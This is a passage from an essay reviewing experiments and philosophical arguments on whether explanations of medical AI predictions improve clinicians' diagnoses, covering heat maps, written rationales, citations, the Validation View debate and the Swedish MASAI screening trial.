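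They also can't assume that the model's agreement is independent evidence. If the anaemic woman's doctor already suspected an ulcer because of the misfiled note, the model's suggestion might seem like a second opinion even though both rely on the same note. The doctor could test this by deleting the note and asking again, preferably several times with and without it, because a model may change its answer when nothing important has changed.

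## Do explanations make diagnoses more accurate?

Researchers have tested explanations by having people diagnose cases with and without them and counting the correct diagnoses. Adding an explanation to an AI's prediction usually improves accuracy by at most a few percentage points, and it seldom helps people notice that the prediction is wrong.

Higher accuracy doesn't by itself show that people used an explanation well. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 scans and a doctor working alone is right about 70. An explanation that persuaded the doctor to accept all the AI's answers would raise the doctor's accuracy to 80%, even if the explanation were nonsense. It would also cause overreliance, which means accepting the AI's advice when it is wrong. The opposite mistake, underreliance, is overriding the AI when it is right. An explanation that reduced both mistakes would produce appropriate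 reliance, and the doctor could then do better than 80%.

To tell whether explanations improve people's judgment or just make them follow the AI more often, an experiment needs to include some wrong predictions and compare explained predictions with predictions shown alone. Many experiments omit one of these. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening*, for example, used only cases in which the advice was correct, so anything that made people follow it more often would have improved their accuracy. The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

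### What explanations add to a bare prediction

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) met both requirements. The team showed 457 American hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be responsible. They diagnosed two cases alone and six with predictions from an AI model, and about half of the clinicians also saw heat maps with the predictions. For three of the six cases, the team deliberately biased the model.

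Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how much it changed, in percentage points.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heat map |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

With the standard model, the heat maps seem to have added 1.5 points. The 95% intervals for the gains without heat maps (0.5 to 5.2) and with them (2.0 to 6.9) overlap a great deal, so this small benefit may be due to chance.

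Explanations helped neurosurgeons about as little. The systematic review describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain MRI scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's predictions, and 88.5% with both predictions and heat maps. The difference between the last two figures was not statistically significant, so chance could easily account for it.

A heat map shows only a location, but other explanations also name what the AI found there. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (Chanda, Hauser and colleagues, 2024) tested whether named findings improve accuracy. In the study, 116 clinicians classified microscope images of skin as melanomas or harmless moles. They worked first alone, then with the AI's diagnosis, and finally with the diagnosis plus the criteria the AI had detected, such as black dots near the edge,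 outlined on the image. Their average balanced accuracy (the mean of sensitivity and specificity) was 66.2% alone, 72.3% with the diagnosis and 73.2% with the criteria added. The diagnosis accounted for nearly all of the gain, and the extra 0.9 points from the criteria were not statistically significant.

The criteria had a much larger effect on how the clinicians felt. Their confidence in their own diagnoses was about 12% higher than with the AI's diagnosis alone, and their trust in the AI's decisions was about 18% higher. A hospital that judged these explanations by asking its doctors about them would have thought them a clear success. But the clinicians' average trust score was almost the same whether the display showed that the AI's certainty was high (6.95) or low (6.96). With the criteria, they also agreed with wrong diagnoses slightly more often (67.9% of the time, against 63%), though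 this difference could be chance too.

The same group then tested a more accurate AI that displayed only the explanation it was most confident in. In Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues (2025), *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, the balanced accuracy of 76 dermatologists rose significantly, from 79.9% with the AI's diagnosis alone to 82.7% with the explanation added, although 20 of them did worse with explanations. The researchers suggest that the result differs from their earlier one because the new explanations were shorter and more likely to be right, and because the dermatologists no longer had to rate their confidence and trust for every image.

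The dermatologists saw every image first with the diagnosis alone and later with the explanation, so the second look may also have helped them by itself. Chanda and colleagues counter that doctors rarely remember individual medical images well, but a comparison group that looked twice without explanations would have been more convincing.

### When the AI is wrong

Jabbour and colleagues used biased models to test directly whether explanations help clinicians notice when a model relies on a shortcut. According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, one of these models predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or over. The heat maps pointed to the problem by highlighting irrelevant features such as low bone density. But to recognize the problem from such a map, a clinician had to notice that the bright area was bone,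 remember that bones thin with age, and infer that the model was responding to age instead of the lungs.

Few seem to have done so. The clinicians who saw heat maps still did 9.1 points worse than they had done alone, compared with a drop of 11.3 points without heat maps. The difference was not statistically significant, but its 95% confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2 points, so the experiment doesn't rule out a useful benefit.

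Written explanations can do more harm, at least to people without medical training. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, asked 623 lay people to classify 12 skin photographs each as melanoma or a harmless mole, with and without AI. The AI was right about ten of the photographs and wrong about two. Some participants saw only its prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images, or a paragraph by GPT-4V, a language model that can process images. GPT-4V wrote its paragraph in support of another model's prediction. (*Nature Medicine* published the work in August 2026, and the figures in DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) match those of the preprint.)

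| What lay people saw | Change when the AI was right | Change when it was wrong | Overall change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Prediction only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| With heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| With similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| With written explanation | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

*(Changes in percentage points, compared with the same people's accuracy without AI.)*

Explanation formats that helped more when the AI was right also hurt more when it was wrong. We would expect this if explanations made people defer more to the AI without making them better at judging whether its predictions were right. Written explanations had the best overall result only because the AI was usually right.

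The misleading paragraphs applied a vague criterion to an ambiguous feature more often than they described something that was not in the photograph, which was rare. One paragraph about a harmless mole gave its mismatched halves as one reason to diagnose melanoma. Unlike a dermatologist, a lay person has little basis for judging how much asymmetry matters. Lay people were also poor judges of an explanation's quality. When the AI was right, the advantage of written explanations over heat maps and similar images was most noticeable among explanations dermatologists had rated as poor.

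An experiment with 220 American physicians suggests that explanations can affect doctors without their noticing. *Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (Kraft, Theissler and colleagues, 2025) cites it as evidence that the format of an explanation matters. The physicians diagnosed chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI. Some saw boxes around the suspicious regions, and others saw a typical X-ray of the disease the AI suggested. When the advice was right, the physicians' accuracy was 92.8% with boxes and 85.3% with the typical X-ray. When it was wrong, their accuracy was 23.6% with boxes and 26.1% with the typical X-ray, a difference that may well be due to chance.

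The physicians who saw boxes also followed the AI's advice more quickly, whether or not it was right. Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how useful they found the advice or how confident they were in their diagnoses. Every prediction in this experiment came with an explanation, so we can't tell whether either format was better than no explanation. Radiologists prepared the boxes and comparison images by hand, and those generated by a real system might be worse.

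### Are doctors harder to mislead?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, on a harder task. The physicians looked at photographs of many skin conditions and typed up to three possible diagnoses for each. A prediction alone raised the accuracy of their first diagnosis by 25.8 points, while a prediction with a written explanation raised it by 17.7. The difference was not significant, so it doesn't show that the explanations did harm. Wrong predictions barely affected the physicians' accuracy, whatever the format.

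Xu attributes this result to how each group used the explanations. In Zewe's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu says that clinicians compare the AI's answer with a diagnosis they have already formed, whereas a lay person may use the explanation to form an initial opinion.

This is plausible, but the experiment is weaker evidence for it than it looks. Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct only 11.5% of the time, so their accuracy could drop very little, whereas lay people, who chose between only two options, started at 69.7% and could drop much further.

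The researchers' measure of deference has a similar weakness. They call participants "deferential" if they were correct only on cases where the AI was also correct. If the AI is wrong about two cases, a physician who never looks at its advice and has an 11.5% chance of getting any case right will miss both about 78% of the time (0.885 × 0.885) and will seem to have deferred. A lay person with 69.7% accuracy would miss both only about 9% of the time.

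To separate the effect of expertise from that of task difficulty, the team gave the physicians' task to 320 medical students, and more of the students than the physicians deferred to the AI. This comparison is fairer, but students who know less dermatology would also miss more of these cases without the AI.

One benefit of written explanations was that the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better, with a correlation of 0.49, compared with 0.08 without AI. That could be valuable in primary care, because a doctor who recognizes that they may be wrong can refer the patient to a dermatologist.

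Doctors can still be misled in their own specialty. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) built CORA, a system that searches guidelines, textbooks and case reports and answers questions with citations. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology answered 16 questions each, saw CORA's answer and sources, judged whether each source supported the answer, and could then revise their own answers. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

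When a physician was right and CORA was wrong, citations that seemed to support CORA's answer went with worse decisions. Physicians kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases if no citation seemed supportive, but in only 8 of 23 if at least one did. When the physician was wrong and CORA was right, such citations went with better decisions. Physicians switched to the correct answer 76.9% of the time if a citation seemed supportive and 34% of the time if none did.

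The citations may have misled the physicians, but physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may also have been more inclined to think that its sources supported it. The researchers did not assign good and bad citations at random, and no group saw the answers without citations. It was also reasonable for physicians to be impressed by a supportive source, since CORA correctly answered 92.9% of the questions for which most raters found one and 65.8% of the others.

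### Step-by-step reasoning

The largest benefit in these experiments came from a language model's written reasoning. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 published teaching cases with CT or MRI images. Some worked without AI, while the others saw output from GPT-4, now well out of date, in one of three formats.

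| Format | GPT-4's own accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Short answer | 75% | +5.0 (not significant) | 90.1% | 30.6% |
| Five ranked diagnoses | 65% (first diagnosis) | +2.5 (not significant) | 87.7% | 80.0% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 | 90.8% | 30.4% |

*(Gains in percentage points. The last two columns cover correct diagnoses with correct explanations and wrong diagnoses with wrong explanations.)*

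Radiologists who saw GPT-4's step-by-step reasoning were 7.2 percentage points more accurate than those who saw a short answer. But asking GPT-4 to reason step by step also made its own diagnoses five points more accurate. The radiologists followed about 90% of correct diagnoses, so this improvement alone could account for up to about 4.5 points of their gain, even if they learned nothing from the reasoning.

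Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove this effect in two ways. When they adjusted statistically for whether the AI's diagnoses and explanations were correct, step-by-step reasoning still performed best. When they looked only at cases in which all three formats were right or all three were wrong, step-by-step reasoning had no significant advantage, and radiologists given ranked diagnoses did slightly better than those given step-by-step reasoning (95.8% against 94.0%). They note that this second analysis leaves out the cases where the AI's help made the most difference.

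The paper concludes that the AI's step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists spot its errors. The figures don't really support this, because radiologists followed wrong diagnoses almost exactly as often with step-by-step reasoning as with a short answer. The short answers averaged 63 words and sometimes included a reason, so the experiment can't show how much a brief reason adds to a bare prediction.

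The ranked list is more worrying, because when its first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists followed it 80% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five possibilities looks complete, so doctors stop looking for a sixth. These percentages come from a handful of cases in each format, and the AI's mistakes differed between formats. The result is still a useful warning, because listing alternatives seems like an obvious way to get doctors to consider other diagnoses.

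### Ignoring good advice

Doctors lose accuracy when they override an AI that is right (underreliance), though following one that is wrong (overreliance) gets most of the attention. *Explainable AI Improves Diagnostic Accuracy in Brain Scans* (Yesil, 2026) describes a trial, published in *The Lancet Digital Health*, in which 50 radiologists and 75 less specialised clinicians each looked for bleeding in 50 head CT scans. They worked without AI, with predictions alone, and with predictions plus marks on the scan. The AI was right 80% of the time. Underreliance reduced performance more than overreliance did, which is also the finding stated in the title of what appears to be an earlier version of the paper, *Underreliance Harms Human-AI Collaboration More Than Overreliance in Medical Imaging*.

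How often doctors reject good advice, compared with how often they accept bad advice, depends partly on the AI's accuracy. If the AI is right about 40 of 50 scans, a doctor has 40 chances to reject good advice and only 10 to accept bad advice. Doctors could therefore be far too suspicious of good advice and still seem, case by case, quite good at resisting the AI's mistakes.

Marked scans raised the odds of a correct diagnosis by a factor of 1.84 when the AI was right. A doctor who would otherwise be right 80% of the time would then be right about 88% of the time. But this compares marked predictions with no AI at all, so some or all of the gain may have come from the prediction rather than the marks. Participants rated marked predictions as slightly more useful than unmarked ones. The marks did not save a significant amount of time, perhaps because clinicians spent time checking them.

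The physicians who used CORA made the same kind of error. In 171 decisions, the physician's first answer was wrong and CORA's was right, and the physician failed to switch to CORA's answer in 61 of them. In 48 decisions, the physician's first answer was right and CORA's was wrong, and the physician gave up the correct answer in 17. This second error, false reliance, is the only one mentioned in the paper's title, but the first was more than three times as common.

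Physicians were especially wary of CORA's answers when no citation seemed to support them. In those cases, CORA alone was right 50 times and the physician alone 25 times. Yet the physicians accepted only 17 of those 50 correct answers. They would have been more accurate if they had always switched to CORA's answer in these cases, though few patients would want their doctor to defer to it as a rule.

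### Giving an opinion before seeing the AI's

If people defer to the AI because they see its answer too early, they could write down their own diagnosis first, as Kempt and Nagel's proposed system would require.

In both of their experiments, Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters if people make a diagnosis before or after seeing the AI's. Some participants gave their own diagnosis first. Others saw the AI's first and later reconsidered their answer with the AI's diagnosis hidden. The order made no significant difference to final accuracy among either lay people or physicians.

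Showing the AI's answer first may have affected deference. It raised the share of deferential lay people by 8.4 points on average, though this difference was not significant. Among physicians who saw written explanations, the share was 19 points higher. These figures use the same flawed measure of deference as before, so some of the people counted as deferential may simply have found the cases difficult.

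The researchers have become more cautious about this result. In the preprint, they called it "clear evidence" for asking the human first. In the published abstract, which Stanford University lists, they write that showing the AI's diagnosis first "may lead to stronger anchoring bias", a tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* more emphatically describes clinicians as noticeably more likely to defer. The cautious version seems right, since final accuracy did not change.

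Spitzer and colleagues cite research on diagnostic software in which suggestions improved accuracy if doctors saw them before forming a hypothesis, but hardly helped afterwards. A doctor who has already settled on a diagnosis may be less likely to accept a suggestion, whether it is right or wrong.

A study by Kraft and colleagues also supports giving advice late. Eight professionals marked brief awakenings in overnight sleep recordings, using AI either from the start or to check their finished work, with or without explanations. Explanations helped most in the final check, where they improved the detection of individual awakenings by about 30% compared with the AI without explanations. But checking took longer, and most participants preferred to have the AI's help from the start.

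With eight participants, the 30% is a rough estimate. The study also measured performance against the same clinical standard that the developers used to train the AI, so participants who moved closer to the AI's answers would tend to score better, even where other experts would have disagreed with that standard.

Physicians can still rely too much on AI after committing to their own answer. Every physician who used CORA answered first, yet they gave up 17 of the 48 correct answers that CORA contradicted. A more certain benefit of answering first is that it leaves a record. Chanda and colleagues could count these reversals only because they knew each physician's first answer, and a hospital could count reversals the same way.

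Zewe's article goes further and suggests that the AI respond to the doctor's hypothesis with other conditions to consider. This would give the doctor alternatives to weigh instead of a verdict to accept. But the radiologists followed the first item on a wrong list, so researchers should test this approach before assuming it is safer.

### Showing the AI's record on similar cases

An alternative is to tell people how often the AI has been right about similar cases, which helped in the five-way comparison mentioned earlier. Wang infers from this that people learn how much to rely on an AI by seeing how well it performs rather than from explanations.

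Suppose an AI reports with 95% confidence that a head scan shows no bleeding. The patient recently had brain surgery, and hospital records show that the AI was wrong on 12 of 40 earlier scans of such patients for which it reported the same confidence. The radiologist now knows that the risk of error is nearer 30% than 5%, and can examine the scan more carefully without knowing why the AI makes more errors after surgery.

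A record of the AI's past performance includes its failures. Xu and colleagues instead showed similar images, but their system retrieved only those whose label matched the AI's prediction, so the images always seemed to support it, even when it was wrong. A performance record also differs from the AI's stated confidence, which made no difference to clinicians' trust in Chanda and colleagues' study and is least helpful when the AI is confidently wrong.

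A record of the AI's accuracy on similar patients can't always replace an explanation. Someone has to decide which patients count as similar, and the hospital needs confirmed diagnoses for those patients. Error rates from small samples are also imprecise. If the AI made 12 errors in 40 scans, its true error rate could reasonably be anywhere from about 18% to 45%. For a rare disease, there may be no similar cases. Wang does not describe the 272 participants as clinicians, so it's unclear whether doctors would benefit as much.

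### Why the results differ

Experiments have given mixed results on whether experts, who may be better able to judge explanations, benefit more from them. In Chanda and colleagues' 2024 study, clinicians with the most experience of skin microscopy gained the most from explanations. Their 2025 study found no such relationship, perhaps because it measured years in dermatology instead of involvement with the technique. *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* found the opposite pattern. Doctors from other specialties benefited, while radiologists were already accurate on most of the cases and had little room to improve.

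These results are compatible if explanations most help readers who know enough to check them but not enough to manage without them, though that is only a guess. Individuals also respond differently. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues report in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* that clinicians vary in trust, reliance and performance when an AI explains its estimate of how far along a pregnancy is. An average gain can therefore hide people who did worse, as 20 dermatologists did in the eye-tracking study.

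Whether an explanation helps can depend on how easily people can check it. *A review on artificial intelligence for the diagnosis of fractures* describes an experiment by Vasconcelos and co-authors in which explanations reduced overreliance on the AI if they were simpler than the task. They did not help with hard tasks, where following the explanation took as much effort as working out the answer. People were also less likely to rely on the AI blindly when they could earn money for correct decisions.

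This fits several of the results above. A mark on a brain scan shows a radiologist where to look, which takes less effort than searching the whole scan. It is harder to work out from a bright patch of bone that a model is responding to age than to diagnose pneumonia in the usual way. A physician can easily check whether a cited source agrees with the answer, but it is harder to judge whether the source applies to the patient.

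An explanation can help doctors catch an AI's errors only if they check it. In the 2025 skin study, Chanda and colleagues tracked the dermatologists' eyes and found that they looked around the images more when they disagreed with the AI. When shown explanations, they averaged 22.7 fixations (brief pauses of the gaze) per case when they disagreed and 16.7 when they agreed. Dermatologists may therefore examine a case less closely when they and the AI make the same error.

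**How often the AI is wrong.** Researchers choose how many wrong predictions to include, and this choice can determine whether explanations seem to help. In Xu and colleagues' experiment with lay people, written explanations added 4.8 points to the benefit of a correct prediction and 6.5 points to the harm of a wrong one. If those figures held at any error rate, written explanations would be better than predictions alone whenever the AI was right more than about 58% of the time. They appeared to help in the experiment, where the AI was right 83% of the time, but would have made people worse off with an AI that was right half the time.

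The harm from a bad model can also outweigh the benefit of a good one. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, one case with the biased model cancelled the gain from about four cases with the standard model, or about two when clinicians saw heat maps. Kraft and colleagues cite a finding that explanations help only when the AI is more accurate than the people using it. In that situation, persuading people to agree with the AI is enough to improve their accuracy.

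Nearly all of these results come from experiments in which participants judged cases on a screen. The dermatologists in Chanda and colleagues' 2025 study saw equal numbers of melanomas and harmless moles, all of which had needed a biopsy, whereas most moles in a clinic are plainly harmless. The physicians in Xu and colleagues' study diagnosed from a photograph and could not examine or question the patient. Participants also knew that their mistakes would not hurt anyone, which could make them more casual about accepting advice or more willing to overrule it.

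Accuracy gains found in experiments may be smaller in routine hospital work. EMJ's *Does AI Improve Diagnostic Accuracy of Intracranial Haemorrhage?* describes a study of 9,954 head CT scans at one medical centre, where AI did not significantly improve radiologists' detection of bleeding or shorten the time to a report. The study tested AI assistance in general, not explanations. But if predictions add little to what radiologists already see in routine work, explanations can do little to improve accuracy except stop radiologists from following the AI when it is wrong.

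## Is proven accuracy enough without an explanation?

If explanations seldom expose a model's errors, hospitals might do better to focus on testing. Holm (2023), in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*, calls this position the Validation View. It holds that a clinician is justified in using a black box's output if the system has passed the tests of safety and reliability that medicine applies to drugs and devices. Holm defends the rival Explanation View, which requires that the clinician be offered an explanation that lets them understand why the system produced the output.

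The two views differ only on whether to use a system that has passed its tests but whose outputs nobody can explain. Hardly anyone in this debate defends using an untested system.

### Treatments that worked before anyone could explain them

The philosopher Alex John London, who defended the accuracy of the asthma predictions, made the case for validation in 2019. Doctors gave aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone understood how it works, and they have used lithium to stabilise mood for half a century without being sure how it does so. It would have been a mistake to withhold either drug until someone could explain it. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard take the other side in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (2022), but note that other writers add penicillin and electroconvulsive therapy to these examples.

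London also argues that treatments with plausible explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they thought removing as much tissue as possible would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that this was false. There was also a sensible rationale for giving high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, but researchers stopped a trial of this treatment early because more of these people were getting lung cancer and dying than in the comparison group.

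London argues that doctors' own judgement is often a black box too. They adjust for a patient's age or other illnesses in ways that they can't fully state and colleagues can't check. A model is at least easy to test on thousands of cases.

London argues that preferring readable models can harm patients when those models are less accurate. Suppose a programme screens 100,000 women, of whom 700 have cancer. If a black box finds 80% of the cancers and a readable model finds 75%, choosing the readable model means missing 35 more cancers. In a passage quoted by Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, London calls a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice" unless there is concrete assurance that other benefits to patients make up for the risk.

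A high AUC alone does not justify deploying a model. Besides restricting models to tested tasks, London would require data from varied settings, trials against standard care and continued checks after deployment. Many products do not meet these requirements. Babic, Gerke and colleagues, in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021), noted that most medical AI had entered the American market by a route that usually requires no clinical trial. Anyone who takes the Validation View seriously should be uneasy about those products too.

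Cinà, Röber and colleagues (2025), in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare*, reply that complex AI tools are more like a radiography machine than a drug. Only specialists may operate a radiography machine, because its users need to control the ways it can fail.

In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?* (2021), Durán and Jongsma draw the opposite lesson from scanners. They point out that physicians take responsibility for using MRI even though they can't fully explain how it works.

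Both points seem right, because operating a machine safely takes some knowledge of it, but much less than a full explanation of how it works. A radiographer has to know that movement blurs an image and metal distorts it, but doesn't need an explanation of each image. Similarly, a dermatologist might need to know that surgical ink raises a model's scores, which is a general fact about the model that researchers discovered by testing. So the comparison with a machine is a good argument for training users and publishing known failures. It supports explaining each output only if some failures leave no other sign that a user could recognise.

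Cinà and colleagues also object that the choice between validation and explanation is a "false dichotomy", since a hospital can have both. London's historical examples don't rule this out. The history of radical mastectomy shows that an explanation can't replace a trial, but it doesn't show that an explanation is useless once a trial has succeeded. An explanation can also be useful earlier, because developers who find that a model relies on something clinically absurd can drop the model before paying for a trial.

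### Explanations that only approximate the model

Babic and colleagues worry mainly about post hoc explanations. They say these give a doctor "ersatz understanding", because the reasons given may not be the ones that produced the output. The explanation may also change completely when a few pixels change. Investigators who rely on it after a mistake could look for the cause in the wrong place.

Holm replies that science has many useful explanations that are not strictly true. The ideal gas law, for instance, treats gas molecules as points that don't attract each other. Real molecules take up space and do attract each other, but the law still helps people understand why the pressure in a sealed container rises when it is heated.

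Engineers know when the gas law fails and roughly how large its errors are, whereas a doctor looking at a heat map usually has no such information about it. Holm accepts that explanation methods have yet to reach the standard of validated scientific models, but thinks it premature to assume that they never will. Holm's reply therefore shows that approximate explanations could be good enough in principle, while Babic and colleagues object to the ones that exist now.

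Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2025) argue in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* that some existing post-hoc explanations are already worth having. (The Hastings Center Report published the final version as *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*.) They point out that human experts' explanations often don't match how the experts reached their judgements, yet doctors rely on those explanations anyway. They also cite two experiments. In one, radiologists looking for lung lesions were 4.7 percentage points more accurate when the AI's predictions came with heat maps. In the other, explanations made people better at predicting how a model's output would change when its input changed.

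The first result is among the more favourable from experiments on explanations; other experiments found smaller gains or none. The second comes from a direct test of one kind of understanding. A doctor who can predict that a model's score would fall without the calcifications knows something true about the model, even if they learned it from a simplified explanation.

Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring also accept that an unfaithful explanation is a poor guide to what the model will do next. They compare it to a manager citing the budget to reject a proposal when the real motive is private. The manager would still reject the proposal if the money arrived.

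They conclude that post hoc explanations are useful. A defender of the Validation View could accept this, because that view holds only that a clinician may use a properly tested system without such explanations.

Marzyeh Ghassemi and two co-authors make a narrower objection in a 2021 paper whose title refers to the "false hope" of current explanation methods. Holm reports that they consider such methods useful for developing fair and reliable systems, but not for justifying individual outputs. One reason is that, as described earlier, a heat map leaves the clinician to guess which feature of a bright region affected the model's output. Ghassemi and her co-authors would rather have "thorough and rigorous validation" across as many different populations as possible.

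Cinà and colleagues answer that this objection applies mainly to images, because a pixel means nothing by itself. In a health record, each input has a name. If an explanation highlights a patient's body mass index and glucose level, a clinician can consider whether those are good reasons for the prediction. The clinician may also notice that the model treated a worrying laboratory result as harmless, and trust the model less for that patient.

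That seems a good answer for health records, as long as the explanation is faithful. For images, Holm suggests adding text that names the important features. But the text would have to come from something with access to what the model used, or it would only put the guess into words. In the skin experiment with lay people, written explanations did the most harm when the AI was wrong.

### From a reliable output to a decision

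Durán and Jongsma offer the Validation View a theory of when to believe a black box. They call it computational reliabilism: people are justified in believing a system's results if the system is a process that yields trustworthy results most of the time. Four kinds of evidence can establish this:

- The system's results agree with known solutions and with experimental data.
- The results don't depend on some quirk of how the developers built the model.
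- Similar systems have a record of success or failure.
- Experts have examined the system and judged it sound.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that explaining a black box with a second program only moves the problem. A user who doubts the model because they can't follow it should also doubt the second program, which they usually can't follow either. This is a strong argument against treating a heat map as proof. It doesn't apply to interpretable models, which need no second program, and Durán and Jongsma count transparency as one more indicator of reliability. They object that requiring interpretable models might defeat the purpose of using AI, but whether it would depends on how much accuracy such models lose.

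Durán and Jongsma do not fully accept the Validation View, though, because they think reliability justifies a physician in believing an output but not yet in acting on it. Their example is an algorithm that warns that a premature baby is likely to develop a dangerous infection. To keep the baby safe, some physicians would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Suppose that 30 of every 100 babies with such a warning would become infected. Treating them all exposes 70 to an unnecessary drug, while waiting leaves 30 without early treatment. Physicians can believe the 30% figure and still disagree about what to do.

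Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021) also discuss this gap between believing and acting in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*. They find some of the argument compelling but "still see reasons for fear".

An explanation of the warning wouldn't settle the antibiotics question either. It might show that the algorithm had relied on a faulty sensor, which would change the 30%, but a physician would still have to decide how many unnecessary treatments are worth one prevented infection.

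Holm's main argument for explanations starts from the same gap. Good medical practice combines evidence with the patient's values, and in shared decision-making the doctor and patient deliberate together. Holm borrows an example in which an opaque system ranks treatments for a woman with breast cancer, recommends removing both breasts, and lists the likely side effects. Her doctor can tell her that the system is very accurate, but can't explain why it predicts better results from this operation than from the alternatives.

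She clearly needs to hear more, but it is harder to say what. "Better results" might mean longer survival or a lower chance of the cancer returning. If so, she needs to know the expected outcomes of each option, which a tested black box could supply. Durán and Jongsma recommend something like this, a ranking of suitable treatments with their risks, which the physician can interpret for the patient without explaining the algorithm. But she might also ask why the larger operation is advisable in her case. If the reason is a genetic test result that she knows to be disputed, only an explanation of the output would reveal it.

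Holm accepts that a clinician may sometimes be justified in deferring to a system solely because its accuracy has been validated, but he says that decisions made jointly with the patient require more than that.

### Does an accurate model help patients?

Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard dispute a different step in London's argument, the inference that accurate models will make patients healthier. A model can help patients only if doctors use it, and doctors may ignore a system they don't understand. Hatherley and colleagues cite research in which people rejected an algorithm's advice even after seeing the algorithm perform well, especially if they were experts or found it opaque.

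A less accurate model could be better for patients if doctors follow it more often. For example, doctors might be right in about 75% of cases on their own. A black box is right in about 90%, but they follow it in only 40% of cases. A readable model is right in about 86%, and they follow it in 80%. If their decision to follow a model is unrelated to whether they or the model are right, they will be correct in 81% of cases with the black box (0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 75) and about 84% with the readable model (0.8 × 86 + 0.2 × 75).

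That is a good reason not to choose between models on test accuracy alone. It is less of a problem for London, because he asks for trials in clinical practice that measure outcomes that matter to patients. The results of such a trial would reflect the doctors' reluctance, so the readable model would do better in this example. We would still need to know how often real doctors behave like the imaginary ones. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard wrote in 2022, fairly at the time, that there was little evidence that even the most accurate systems benefited patients. Some evidence has since come from breast screening.

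### Do readable models lose accuracy?

London's argument matters most if readable models are less accurate. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whose work Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard describe, denies that they are generally less accurate. She argues that simple models often match neural networks once developers have prepared the data well, particularly when the inputs have natural meanings. Readability can improve accuracy, because developers who can see what a model is doing can fix it and try again. Rudin thinks nobody should use a black box for a high-stakes decision until they have shown that no readable model can match it.

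The evidence supports her on structured data, such as age, diagnoses and laboratory results. Caruana and colleagues' readable pneumonia model was slightly more accurate than a common black-box method. Cinà and colleagues cite a readable stroke model that matched the most accurate algorithms. *Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* (Abgrall, Holder and colleagues, 2024) reports that the difference in accuracy is often minimal on detailed, structured medical data. Even Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may have little advantage on such data.

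Readable models are harder to build for raw signals and images. Abgrall and colleagues describe a commercial system that predicts low blood pressure from the shape of the pressure wave in an artery. Its developers selected its variables from millions of candidates and combinations, and its output has no simple physiological explanation. In imaging, Rudin and Joanna Radin point to networks that were designed with readable steps and lost little accuracy. The arthritis and prostate cancer comparisons described earlier gave similar results. But those tasks suit readable models unusually well, so a readable screening model might still lose accuracy.

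When an interpretable model is as accurate as a black box, London and Rudin have little to disagree about. London's warning is about lives lost through lower accuracy, so it gives no reason to prefer a black box that isn't more accurate.

### The MASAI trial

The Swedish MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) comes close to meeting the Validation View's standard. When its final results appeared in early 2026, AuntMinnie's *AI-mammography finds more interval cancers, reduces workload* described it as the only randomised trial of AI-supported mammography screening to have reported results. The analysis covered 53,043 women whose mammograms were read with AI and 52,872 whose were read without it (The ASCO Post, *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening*).

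Lång, Josefsson and colleagues describe the trial's design in an earlier safety analysis, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*. In the control group, two radiologists read every exam, as is standard in Sweden. In the AI group, Transpara first gave each exam its usual score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read exams with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. Before each session, a radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's exams to read.

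The radiologists in the AI group saw the risk score for every exam. If it was 8 or higher, they could also see marks on suspicious calcifications and soft-tissue lesions, each with its own score, but only after reading the exam without the marks. Lång and colleagues describe no further explanation, such as what counted for or against cancer. They expected the scores to influence the radiologists, and hoped this influence would lead to more recalls of women with high-risk exams and fewer false alarms on low-risk ones.

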